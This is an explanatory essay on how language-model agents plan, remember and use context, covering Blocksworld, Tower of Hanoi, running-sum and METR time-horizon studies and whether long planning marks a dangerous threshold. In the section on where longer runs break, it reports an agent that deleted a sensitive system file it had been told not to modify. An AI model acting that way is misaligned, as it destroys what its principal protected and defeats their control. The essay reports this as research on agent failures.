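# Planning, memory and context in language-model agents, and whether longer planning marks the line to danger

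## What planning, memory and context mean in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that works toward a goal by using a large language model to choose each action. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. In an agent, other software carries out the actions specified in the text, such as running a command, opening a file or sending an email, then passes the result back to the model and prompts it for the next one. Companies sell such agents for programming, research and office work, and a single run can last for hours.

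The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It runs the loop, executes the actions and manages the record of what has happened so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), uses "agent" and "harness" almost interchangeably, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, reserves "agent" for the part that picks the actions. It is simplest to call the whole system the agent and the software around the model the harness. The distinction matters in practice because, as *The Horizon Gap* reports, the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

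How far ahead agents can plan and how much information they can retain as they work matter to a dispute about safety. Some researchers hold that an AI system becomes dangerous in a new way once it can plan over long periods, and they have proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable systems of that kind. Whether long-term planning is a good place to draw the line depends partly on what "planning" means, and people use the word for several different abilities.

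### One turn of the loop

Suppose an online shop rejects every order placed on 29 February. A programmer opens Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and types "orders fail on leap days, find out why and fix it". Going by Bolin's description, Codex would handle the request roughly as follows.

Before the model produces anything, the harness assembles a prompt, the full text the model will receive. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may ask for, a description of which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, a note of the current folder and, last, the programmer's sentence. Most of these items have a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give them.

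The model reads this prompt and produces a request to run the shop's tests. It cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs them and adds both the request and the output to the end of the list. The output shows one failed test, in the file that handles dates. The harness then calls the model a second time and sends the whole list again. The model requests the file, and the harness appends its contents. On the third call, the model requests an edit to a line that sets February to 28 days in every year. On the fourth, it requests another run of the tests, which pass. On the fifth, it requests no tool and writes the programmer a message explaining the fault and the repair. A message without a tool request ends the loop and returns control to the person. Everything from the programmer's sentence to that message is one turn.

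The model keeps nothing from any of these five calls. Codex's requests are stateless, so each one must contain everything the model needs, and the harness provides continuity by sending the growing list each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and write, on average a little shorter than an English word), the hundredth call sends 200,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together send about ten million. Processing this much text takes a lot of computation. Servers reduce it by reusing their earlier computation for the part of the prompt that has not changed, which is why Codex adds to the end of the list where it can and leaves the beginning alone.

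In Codex, little is lost when a turn ends. The corrected file stays on the disk. If the programmer replies in the same conversation, the harness sends the old list with the new message added at the end. The list includes the model's earlier reasoning, both as a readable summary and in an encrypted form that OpenAI's server can decode. More is lost when the programmer starts a new conversation the next day. The new prompt contains the general instructions and the folder name, but not the failed test or the reason the line changed. That reason is lost unless someone wrote it in a file, and so is anything else the programmer mentioned, such as a request to leave the payment code alone.

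Information can also disappear in the middle of a turn. Every model has a context window, which is the most text it can take into account in one call, including both input and output. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill the window. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the long list with a shorter one that represents it, so the agent can continue.

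### Three things called planning

The bug-fixing agent might begin by writing a list of steps: run the tests, find the failing one, correct the file, run the tests again. This is plan-making, which means producing a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. Most people have this in mind when they ask whether a machine can plan, and it is comparatively easy to study because the plan is written down. Codex gives its model a tool for recording and updating a plan, which then becomes part of the prompt.

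Designers debate how much of a plan an agent should fix in advance. Chen and colleagues describe approaches ranging from settling every step before acting to choosing one step, looking at the result and choosing again. Complete plans take little computation and are easy to inspect, but they fail when something happens that the plan did not allow for. One experiment that the survey reviews compared the two approaches on tasks in which an agent queries and combines data. Planning everything first, and replanning only when something went wrong, was as accurate as step-by-step planning and used between a third and a half as many tokens. The tasks were well defined, so the result is weak evidence about messier settings, but it does show that frequent replanning is not a sign of better planning.

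Lookahead is a different matter. A model looks ahead when it chooses its present output because of something it has represented as coming later. Take a model that writes "an" and then "umbrella". It may have settled on the umbrella first and picked the article to suit, or it may have written "an" for some other reason and then found a noun to fit. The sentence comes out the same. To tell these apart, researchers have to examine the computation inside the model, or design a task that a model can only pass by working ahead silently. (In Chen and colleagues' survey "lookahead" means something else, a technique in which an agent runs a simulation of its surroundings forward to see what an action would do. That is closer to plan-making.)

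The third ability is sustained pursuit, which means keeping to a goal over a long run while revising the plan as results come in. An agent with this ability shows what Chen and colleagues call coherence. Its actions stay consistent with one goal and one picture of the situation, and it does not drift, forget earlier commitments or contradict itself.

One might expect sustained pursuit to follow from a good enough record of the past. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, argue that it does not, because a history is full of things that used to be true. Their example is a household robot whose notes describe a microwave as both open and closed, which leaves it unclear whether the robot must open the door before putting a mug inside. What the agent needs is an estimate of how things stand now. Decision theorists write this as a belief state,

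b<sub>t</sub>(s) = P(s<sub>t</sub> = s | h<sub>t</sub>),

the probability that the world is in state s at step t, given the whole history h<sub>t</sub> of actions and observations up to then. In principle, an agent with the right belief state could throw the history away and choose just as well.

Luo and colleagues built a harness that approximates this in words. It lists the relevant objects and their current condition, what the agent still has to find out, and what it still has to bring about. A checking component compares each update with the evidence. The harness also checks for what the team calls belief trapping, in which the agent keeps acting without making progress. The agent may repeat a useless action, cycle through the same actions, or change things unrelated to what it still has to learn or do. With each of three language models, the harness scored higher overall than every alternative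 on four sets of tasks. Its largest relative gain over the best competitor was about 23% on simulated household chores and 38% on one set of diagnosis problems. Several earlier methods that Luo and colleagues discuss already store, summarize or reorganize the history. This suggests that knowing the current state of a task is a separate problem from knowing what happened, and that capable models still have trouble with it.

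An agent can be good at plan-making, lookahead or sustained pursuit without being good at the other two. One agent might write an excellent plan and stop following it by step forty. Another can work for a whole day without a real plan, by running the tests, fixing whatever fails first and running them again. A model might also look ahead within a sentence but be very bad at keeping a project on course. Evidence about one of these abilities is therefore only limited evidence about the others.

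### Long tasks, long context and long-term memory

The word "long" causes similar confusion. Chen and colleagues separate three properties that researchers often conflate. The number of decisions or actions a task requires is a property of the task, the number of tokens a model can attend to at once is a property of the model, and how much information from one step or session is still available at a later one is a property of the whole system. Each can be large while the others are small.

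An agent that renames a function across 3,000 files takes thousands of steps, but it can treat each file separately and needs to remember only the old name, the new name and which files are done. If the harness discards everything else after each file, a very small context window could be enough.

A lawyer who pastes an 800-page contract into a chat and asks which clause covers late delivery needs a model with a long context window. But the task is a single step, and if the system stores nothing between sessions, the lawyer will have to paste the contract again next time.

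Long-term memory without either of the others is just as ordinary. An assistant that stores a user's preference for metric units and applies it months later to a question about a recipe has carried information across sessions, even though its tasks and prompts were all short.

A bigger context window does not by itself make an agent better at long tasks, and an agent with a small window can still do them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it wrote that the model stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. That is more tokens than any Claude model's window holds, and the notes make up part of the difference.

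"Long-term" is also ambiguous. It can mean beyond the current attempt at a task or beyond the current session with a user. These differ because an attempt may span several sessions, or a session may include several attempts. In either case, something outside the context window has to store the information.

### Where information can sit

An agent stores information in three places. Its short-term memory is whatever is in the context window now. Google's 2024 developer guide *Long context* also compares the window to human short-term memory. Its long-term memory is whatever the harness or the agent has stored outside the window and can bring back, such as notes, files or a searchable database. The third place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. In the leap-day example, the rules of the programming language are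 in the weights, the failing test is in the window, and a line in a project file about how to start the test server is in long-term memory.

The window is the most immediate of the three, and in late 2026 it is large. A token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. A million tokens would then be 600,000 to 800,000 words. Google equates a million tokens with eight average-length novels or 50,000 lines of code. All four current Claude models have million-token windows, and several older ones have 200,000, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. At the 2,000 tokens a step assumed earlier, an agent would reach that input limit in 461 steps. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists up to a million. The larger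 Gemini 4 Argon has 1,048,576, shared by its input, reasoning and answer, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*). Models that anyone can download may have smaller windows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, for example, has up to 256,000 tokens.

Context windows grew very fast and then more or less stopped growing. According to Google's guide, most models could once process only 8,000 tokens at a time. Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a two-million-token window, about twice the size of those in the leading models above. Larger windows are therefore not the main reason agents have been able to take on longer work since 2024.

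Models do not use all of a context window equally well. Chen and colleagues note that models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near its ends, and researchers have begun to use the term "context rot" for the problems that appear as a context grows. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a single planted fact in a million tokens more than 99% of the time, but warned that accuracy fell when there were several facts to find. The window size a developer reports is an upper limit on what the model can take in, and the model may make use of less.

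Long-term memory has almost no size limit, but stored information has no effect until something brings it back into the context window. MemGPT, an influential system, borrowed its design from operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk as programs need it. Another, Generative Agents, gave simulated characters a dated diary and selected entries by how recent, important and relevant they were. It also had the model periodically draw general conclusions from the entries and store them. Retrieval can still go wrong. In one evaluation that Chen and colleagues describe, reliability fell as irrelevant sessions accumulated around the relevant one, long before the store was close to full.

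The weights persist across sessions and take up no room in the window, but ordinary use does not change them. OpenAI lists the end of April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, so any later information has to reach the model through its context. Some researchers are trying to store an agent's experience in weights instead. SEAM, a system also covered in Chen and colleagues' survey, leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small add-on from the agent's successful runs. Most agents now in use, though, learn from experience by saving notes and retrieving them later.

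### Three forms of the question

These distinctions split the claim that long planning makes agents dangerous into three claims, each of which would need different evidence to test it. Here, "serious harm" means damage that people cannot easily undo, such as stolen data, wrecked systems, injury or death.

A single clear case could refute the claim that serious harm requires long planning. An agent would have to do serious damage while planning only a few steps ahead, or after losing track of its plan altogether. Anyone who defends the claim also has to say which ability they mean, since an agent might be poor at making plans and still be dangerous because it keeps trying.

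Long planning could be sufficient for danger in the sense that it makes serious harm likely, more or less regardless of what the agent is for, what it has access to and who is watching. This version is worth testing because the stricter one, that long planning always leads to harm, would fail as soon as one agent pursued a goal for weeks and hurt nobody. A test would compare agents that can work for equally long but differ in their instructions, permissions or supervision. If the harm varies with those differences, planning is at most one of its causes.

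A measurable line at which danger rises sharply would require a scale for planning, a scale for harm, and a bend in the curve that relates them. One candidate for the planning scale is an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. If danger rises smoothly along such a scale, a government can still set and enforce a limit, as it does for driving speed, but that limit won't correspond to any sharp change in danger. A better harness, the software around a model, lengthens the tasks that the model can finish, so the same model could fall on either side of the line depending on its harness.

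## Making a plan and carrying it out: Blocksworld and the running-sum test

Researchers have disputed since at least 2022 whether language models can plan. That year, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University released *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests. Much of the dispute has been about Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. A person can check a short Blocksworld plan by hand and a program can check a very long one, so there is no doubt about whether an answer is right.

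### One problem by hand

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes four legal moves. The arm can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another block, put the block it holds on the table, or stack it on another block. It holds one block at a time, and it can lift a block or stack another on it only if the top of that block is clear. Each move has preconditions and effects, written in a formal language called PDDL. For example, the arm can pick up a block only if the block is on the table and clear and the arm is empty. After the move, the arm holds the block, and all three conditions are false.

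Here is a problem from *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), with the blocks renamed. At the start, A is on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table. The goal is to have D on C and A on B.

| Step | Move | On the table afterwards | In the arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (start) | A on B on C; D | nothing |
| 1 | unstack A from B | B on C; D | A |
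| 2 | put down A | A; B on C; D | nothing |
| 3 | unstack B from C | A; C; D | B |
| 4 | put down B | A; B; C; D | nothing |
| 5 | pick up D | A; B; C | D |
| 6 | stack D on C | A; B; D on C | nothing |
| 7 | pick up A | B; D on C | A |
| 8 | stack A on B | A on B; D on C | nothing |

Half of the goal is already met at the start, since A is on B. But D can't go on C until B is out of the way, and B can't move while A is on top of it. The plan therefore has to take A off B and put it back later, so a program that never undoes a part of the goal it has already reached can't solve the problem. Eight moves is the minimum, because taking A off B and putting it back takes four, and moving B and D takes two each.

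Four blocks can be arranged on the table in 73 ways, few enough to try them all, but ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091. Classical planners, programs that search through such arrangements using the formal rules, rely on shortcuts to avoid visiting most of them.

### Early scores and the disguised puzzles

The first PlanBench problems were about as hard as this one. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they had at most five blocks, and most could be solved in eight moves or fewer. GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM did poorly at finding any valid plan and at finding the shortest one. A preliminary human baseline for finding the shortest plan was 70%. GPT-4 beat the earlier GPT models with every style of prompt, but the group's second paper, also titled *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), still judged language models ineffective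 at planning on their own. Extra training on Blocksworld examples helped only a little.

The group also gave models the same puzzles with the names disguised. "Pick up" might become "attack", for example, but the rules stayed the same. A classical planner uses only the rules, so the change doesn't affect it. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) explains that the disguise tests how far a language model's plans depend on common-sense knowledge about things like blocks. They depended on it almost completely. With disguised names and one worked example in the prompt, one model solved 17 of 600 problems and another solved one.

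Kambhampati's argument rests largely on results like these. In his view, a language model does approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles the plans in its training data without working out how each action changes the state of the world. Such a plan will often look sensible, and on familiar problems it will sometimes be valid. Others can test this view by including in the prompt the translation from the disguised names back to the ordinary ones. If a model could really chain reasoning steps together, its two scores should then be much closer.

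Some of the early failures may have occurred because models misread the starting position, which would make them fail however well they planned. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that models given PlanBench's original prompt often made this mistake. Its remedy was to have the model restate the position in a few words before planning.

Kambhampati and colleagues still saw a role for language models in planning. In a 2024 position paper they proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests plans and separate programs check them. Suppose the model proposes to lift B in the problem above while A is still on it. The checker rejects the plan and reports that B is not clear, and the model tries again until a plan passes. A plan that passes is valid, provided the formal description is correct. But somebody has to write the checker, which is easy for blocks and much harder for a marketing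 campaign. Programming falls somewhere between the two, and a coding agent that runs a project's tests after each edit already works in roughly this way. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* proposes having the model criticize its own plans, so nobody has to write a checker, but a plan that passes is no longer guaranteed to be valid.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, raised the scores in 2024. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), OpenAI's o1 solved 247 of 600 disguised problems with one example in the prompt, and 224 when the names were random strings and there was no example. That was far better than any earlier model. But Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600, taking about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1 took well over a minute.

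### Frontier models against planning programs

PlanBench is too easy to separate the newest models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a harder test built from eight kinds of problem in the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, elevator control, package delivery and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The test has 45 newly generated tasks of each kind, so those exact tasks could not have been in any model's training data. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The classical planners they were compared with had 30 minutes per task on modest hardware. The scores below are out of 360 and come from a version of the paper updated in 2026.

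| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In this table, a general-purpose language model solved more tasks than either Scorpion Maidu or DecStar, each of which won a track of the 2023 competition, so the general claim that language models can't plan is wrong. The model also handled disguised names without needing a translation, which is a harder test than the one Kambhampati's group had set. All the models in the table are older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

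In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other puzzles from their structure alone, even when every name was replaced by a random string, so recall from training may have helped it on those four. It never identified the other four, yet replacing the names lost it only seven of the 141 tasks it had solved there with ordinary names. I think this is the best evidence in the paper, because recall of a known puzzle is least likely to explain the result on those four.

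The scores are weaker evidence of search ability than they seem. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. The eight-move plan above does this too, with all four blocks on the table after step 4. This method works for any number of blocks and requires little looking ahead. With 477 blocks, the main difficulty is writing out many hundreds of moves without losing track of where the blocks are. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. The classical planners also did much better on some kinds of problem, such as coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34 of 45 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. The language models used orders of magnitude more energy than the classical planners.

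Only Kambhampati's claim about guarantees still holds. A language model may return an invalid plan or miss a plan that exists, and its output doesn't reliably show whether either has happened. Corrêa and colleagues themselves used a checker to reject invalid plans, and they suggest combining language models with classical planners.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, after o1 but before these results, Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started a public argument about what such failures mean. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

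To move N disks, one first moves the N − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the others back on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, which gives

M(N) = 2<sup>N</sup> − 1.

Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to list every move. Their accuracy fell as the number of disks rose, then collapsed to about zero, starting at seven or eight disks. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

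In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test. Models sometimes cut a long list short, stating that they did so to keep the answer brief, and the grading program counted this as failure. Another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution in its larger versions, a flaw that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticizes. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens. The models produced correct programs in under 5,000 tokens, with very high accuracy, though Lawsen acknowledges running only a few trials.

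Lack of space was a poor explanation for the failures. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, but most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with ten disks, the first illegal move usually came within the first hundred or so moves, long before any limit. They also dropped the largest Hanoi puzzles and the unsolvable River Crossing ones.

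The program test is also weak evidence, because the Hanoi algorithm is famous and a model can reproduce it from training. Apple's own finding that supplying the algorithm made no difference is more informative. A model given the algorithm has no plan left to find, so it must have failed at carrying the plan out. The models also mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, where the solution is only 11 moves long. The length of the solution can't explain that failure, so it remains fair evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 were bad at some kinds of plan-making.

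### A test with no planning in it

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) also thought that the Hanoi failures came from execution, and they designed a test to measure execution alone. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each round it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the total is 88, then 57, then −7.

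The sequence of words serves as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to look up numbers, add them and keep the total. In the main version, it had to answer at once, without written reasoning. Nearly every model got the first round right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of reaching the fifteenth round without a mistake. Models were close to perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, but they went wrong when they had to do both and also keep track of the current state.

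### How small errors compound

Suppose that a model completes each step correctly with probability p, that the steps are independent of one another, and that any error is final. The probability of completing H steps in a row is then p multiplied by itself H times. To find the number of steps that the model completes with probability s, set

p<sup>H</sup> = s.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

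H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with probability 50% | With probability 80% | With probability 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. The illusion in the paper's title is that such gains look trivial on tests of single steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that the link between accuracy and length could reconcile slow gains on short tests with the exponential growth in task length that the evaluator METR has measured. The last column shows that a model with an even chance of finishing 693 steps can finish only ten with 99% reliability.

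Both assumptions fail in practice. Real agents can often detect and fix an error, such as by editing a file again after a test fails, so the formula can be too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, because p is not constant. In the running-sum test, accuracy per round fell as the rounds went on.

That decline might have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at round 100. They counted an answer as right if the model had added the correct number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

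Some models did worse at round 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Length hardly affected very large models. But every model, including the very large ones, made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training rewards a language model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

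They looked for the same pattern in logs of failed agents from three more realistic benchmarks, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it. Those figures are rough because they come from reading error descriptions and judging which ones fit.

### What written reasoning changes

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at round 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained these models to get the answer right rather than to continue the text. Another is that the test removed old reasoning from the history, so the models worked out each round from scratch.

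Even when prompted to think step by step, Gemma 3 models did worse after a history of errors. Telling models to recheck earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and sometimes introduced new mistakes. Deleting all but the most recent rounds worked better, so a harness can sometimes improve an agent by removing part of its history. This can work in the running-sum test because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier rounds, which is rarely true of a real project.

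Written reasoning also let models handle far more words at once. In another version of the test, the model received many words together and reported only the final sum. Without reasoning, even very large models could not manage more than about six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. Sums are unusually easy because a model can in principle add the numbers in any order or in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, where order matters. Again, models needed written reasoning to get beyond a step or two.

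### A million moves without an error

Later the same year, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) returned to the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system correctly made all 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without trained reasoning. The larger GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of the 360 planning tasks described above.

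Each call to the model handled only one move. It received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system made several calls for each move and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because those were signs of faulty reasoning.

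If a single call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>).

At p = 0.999, a system without voting would make about a thousand errors on average over the full puzzle. With k = 3, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. This also assumes that calls for the same move are independent, but errors clustered on a few positions, one of which needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding the suspicious answers reduced the clustering.

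Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly in the running-sum test. A likely reason for the difference is that their voters all read the same long history, including its mistakes, while each call in Meyerson and colleagues' system started from a short, clean description of the current position.

In the million-move run, people supplied the strategy, the format was checkable, and the task divided neatly into tiny steps. Few real projects offer all of these. But the run shows that a system can complete a very long task without anyone planning far ahead. The model never planned more than one move ahead in any call, yet the system carried out a plan of more than a million steps. A rule that applied only to models capable of long-range planning would not cover such a system.

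### Where longer runs break

Puzzles and sums are clean tests, but they don't show which weakness matters most in ordinary agent work. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to find out by labelling failures. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms, for a total of 3,132 runs. For the web and operating-system tests, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved, then lengthened them by adding steps or joining several tasks together.

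As tasks grew longer, performance held up for a while and then dropped sharply, at a different point in each setting. It was most fragile in the robot-arm setting, where GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% on progressively longer ones.

A language model then read each failed run and assigned it a cause. Planning errors were the most common label for both models, assigned to 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5-mini lost information it needed in 18% of its failures, compared with 2% for Claude Sonnet 4, which more often misread what had happened in its surroundings or misunderstood the instruction. Planning errors also made up a larger share of failures with the robot arms (95%) than with operating-system commands (37%).

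Wang and colleagues' largest category of failure, planning errors, includes cases where the agent divides the task up badly and cases where it has a suitable plan but issues the wrong command. Sinha and colleagues would call the second kind a failure of execution, which the running-sum test was built to separate from planning. The size of the category therefore doesn't show that most long runs fail for lack of a good plan. The labels are also uncertain. On 40 sample runs, the judging model agreed well with one human expert (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). In their main text, Wang and colleagues attribute 27.5% of failures to memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions, but the figures in their appendix imply about 15%.

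The paper distinguishes two kinds of memory failure, and this distinction is more useful than the percentages. In the first kind, the information has left the context window because the history grew too long or a summary omitted it. In the second, the information is still in the window, but the agent acts against it. In one example, an agent was instructed not to modify sensitive system files, but later wrote and ran a script that deleted one. The instruction was in its context the whole time, so a larger window would not have helped.

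## How long a task agents can finish: METR's time horizon

Blocksworld plans and running sums are so unlike ordinary work that scores on them give little idea of how big a job an agent could take over. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures this more directly by estimating an agent's time horizon. This is the length of task that the agent has a given chance of finishing, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress, and the time horizon comes closer than other available measures to a scale on which a government could set a limit.

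### How METR measures it

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on tasks such as finding out why a program that trains a small image classifier gives bad results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people succeed, in two, four and eight hours, it is a four-hour task (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8). If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length instead.

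An agent then attempts the task six to eight times without human help, within a limit on time and tokens. A scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff review the ones that look like cheating. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

Next, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. The model that METR sets out in a March 2026 note on its statistics is equivalent to

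p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where p is the probability that the agent completes a task of length t. If t equals h, then p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other level of success:

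p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>.

METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. It doesn't report one at 99%, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

If an agent has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, its 80% horizon is one eighth of its 50% horizon. The term in brackets is 1/4 at p = 0.8, so (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup> = 1/8, which gives 1/β = 1.5 and β ≈ 0.67. METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were close to these, at just under 12 hours and about 70 minutes.

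The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task's length. The agent then has a half-life, so if it completes half of 12-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks. This is the compounding formula from the running-sum test, with hours in place of steps. It gives this agent an 80% horizon of 12 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 3.9 hours.

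| Chance of success | Horizon on METR's curve (β = 0.67) | Horizon in the half-life model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 44 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 96 hours | 28 hours |

On METR's curve, an agent fails more short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and completes more long ones. Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but a more likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

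Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If each attempt were an independent draw that depended only on the model and the length of the task, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The observed figure was 83%. This counts against the idea that agents fail mainly through random slips, since random slips would make results vary more between attempts at the same task.

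Part of the difference comes from the shape of METR's curve. The curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and a few such failures flatten the fit. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. For a 50% horizon of nine hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the disagreement disappears.

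The choice between the two curves hardly affects how models rank. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and found that they ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The choice matters much more at very high or low success rates. An employer usually needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time, but someone attacking a computer network can often try again and may be content with one success in five. At a 20% success rate, the two curves give horizons that differ by more than a factor of three. The January 2026 tasks can't show which curve is more accurate, because none is longer than 30 hours.

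### The record from 2025 to late 2026

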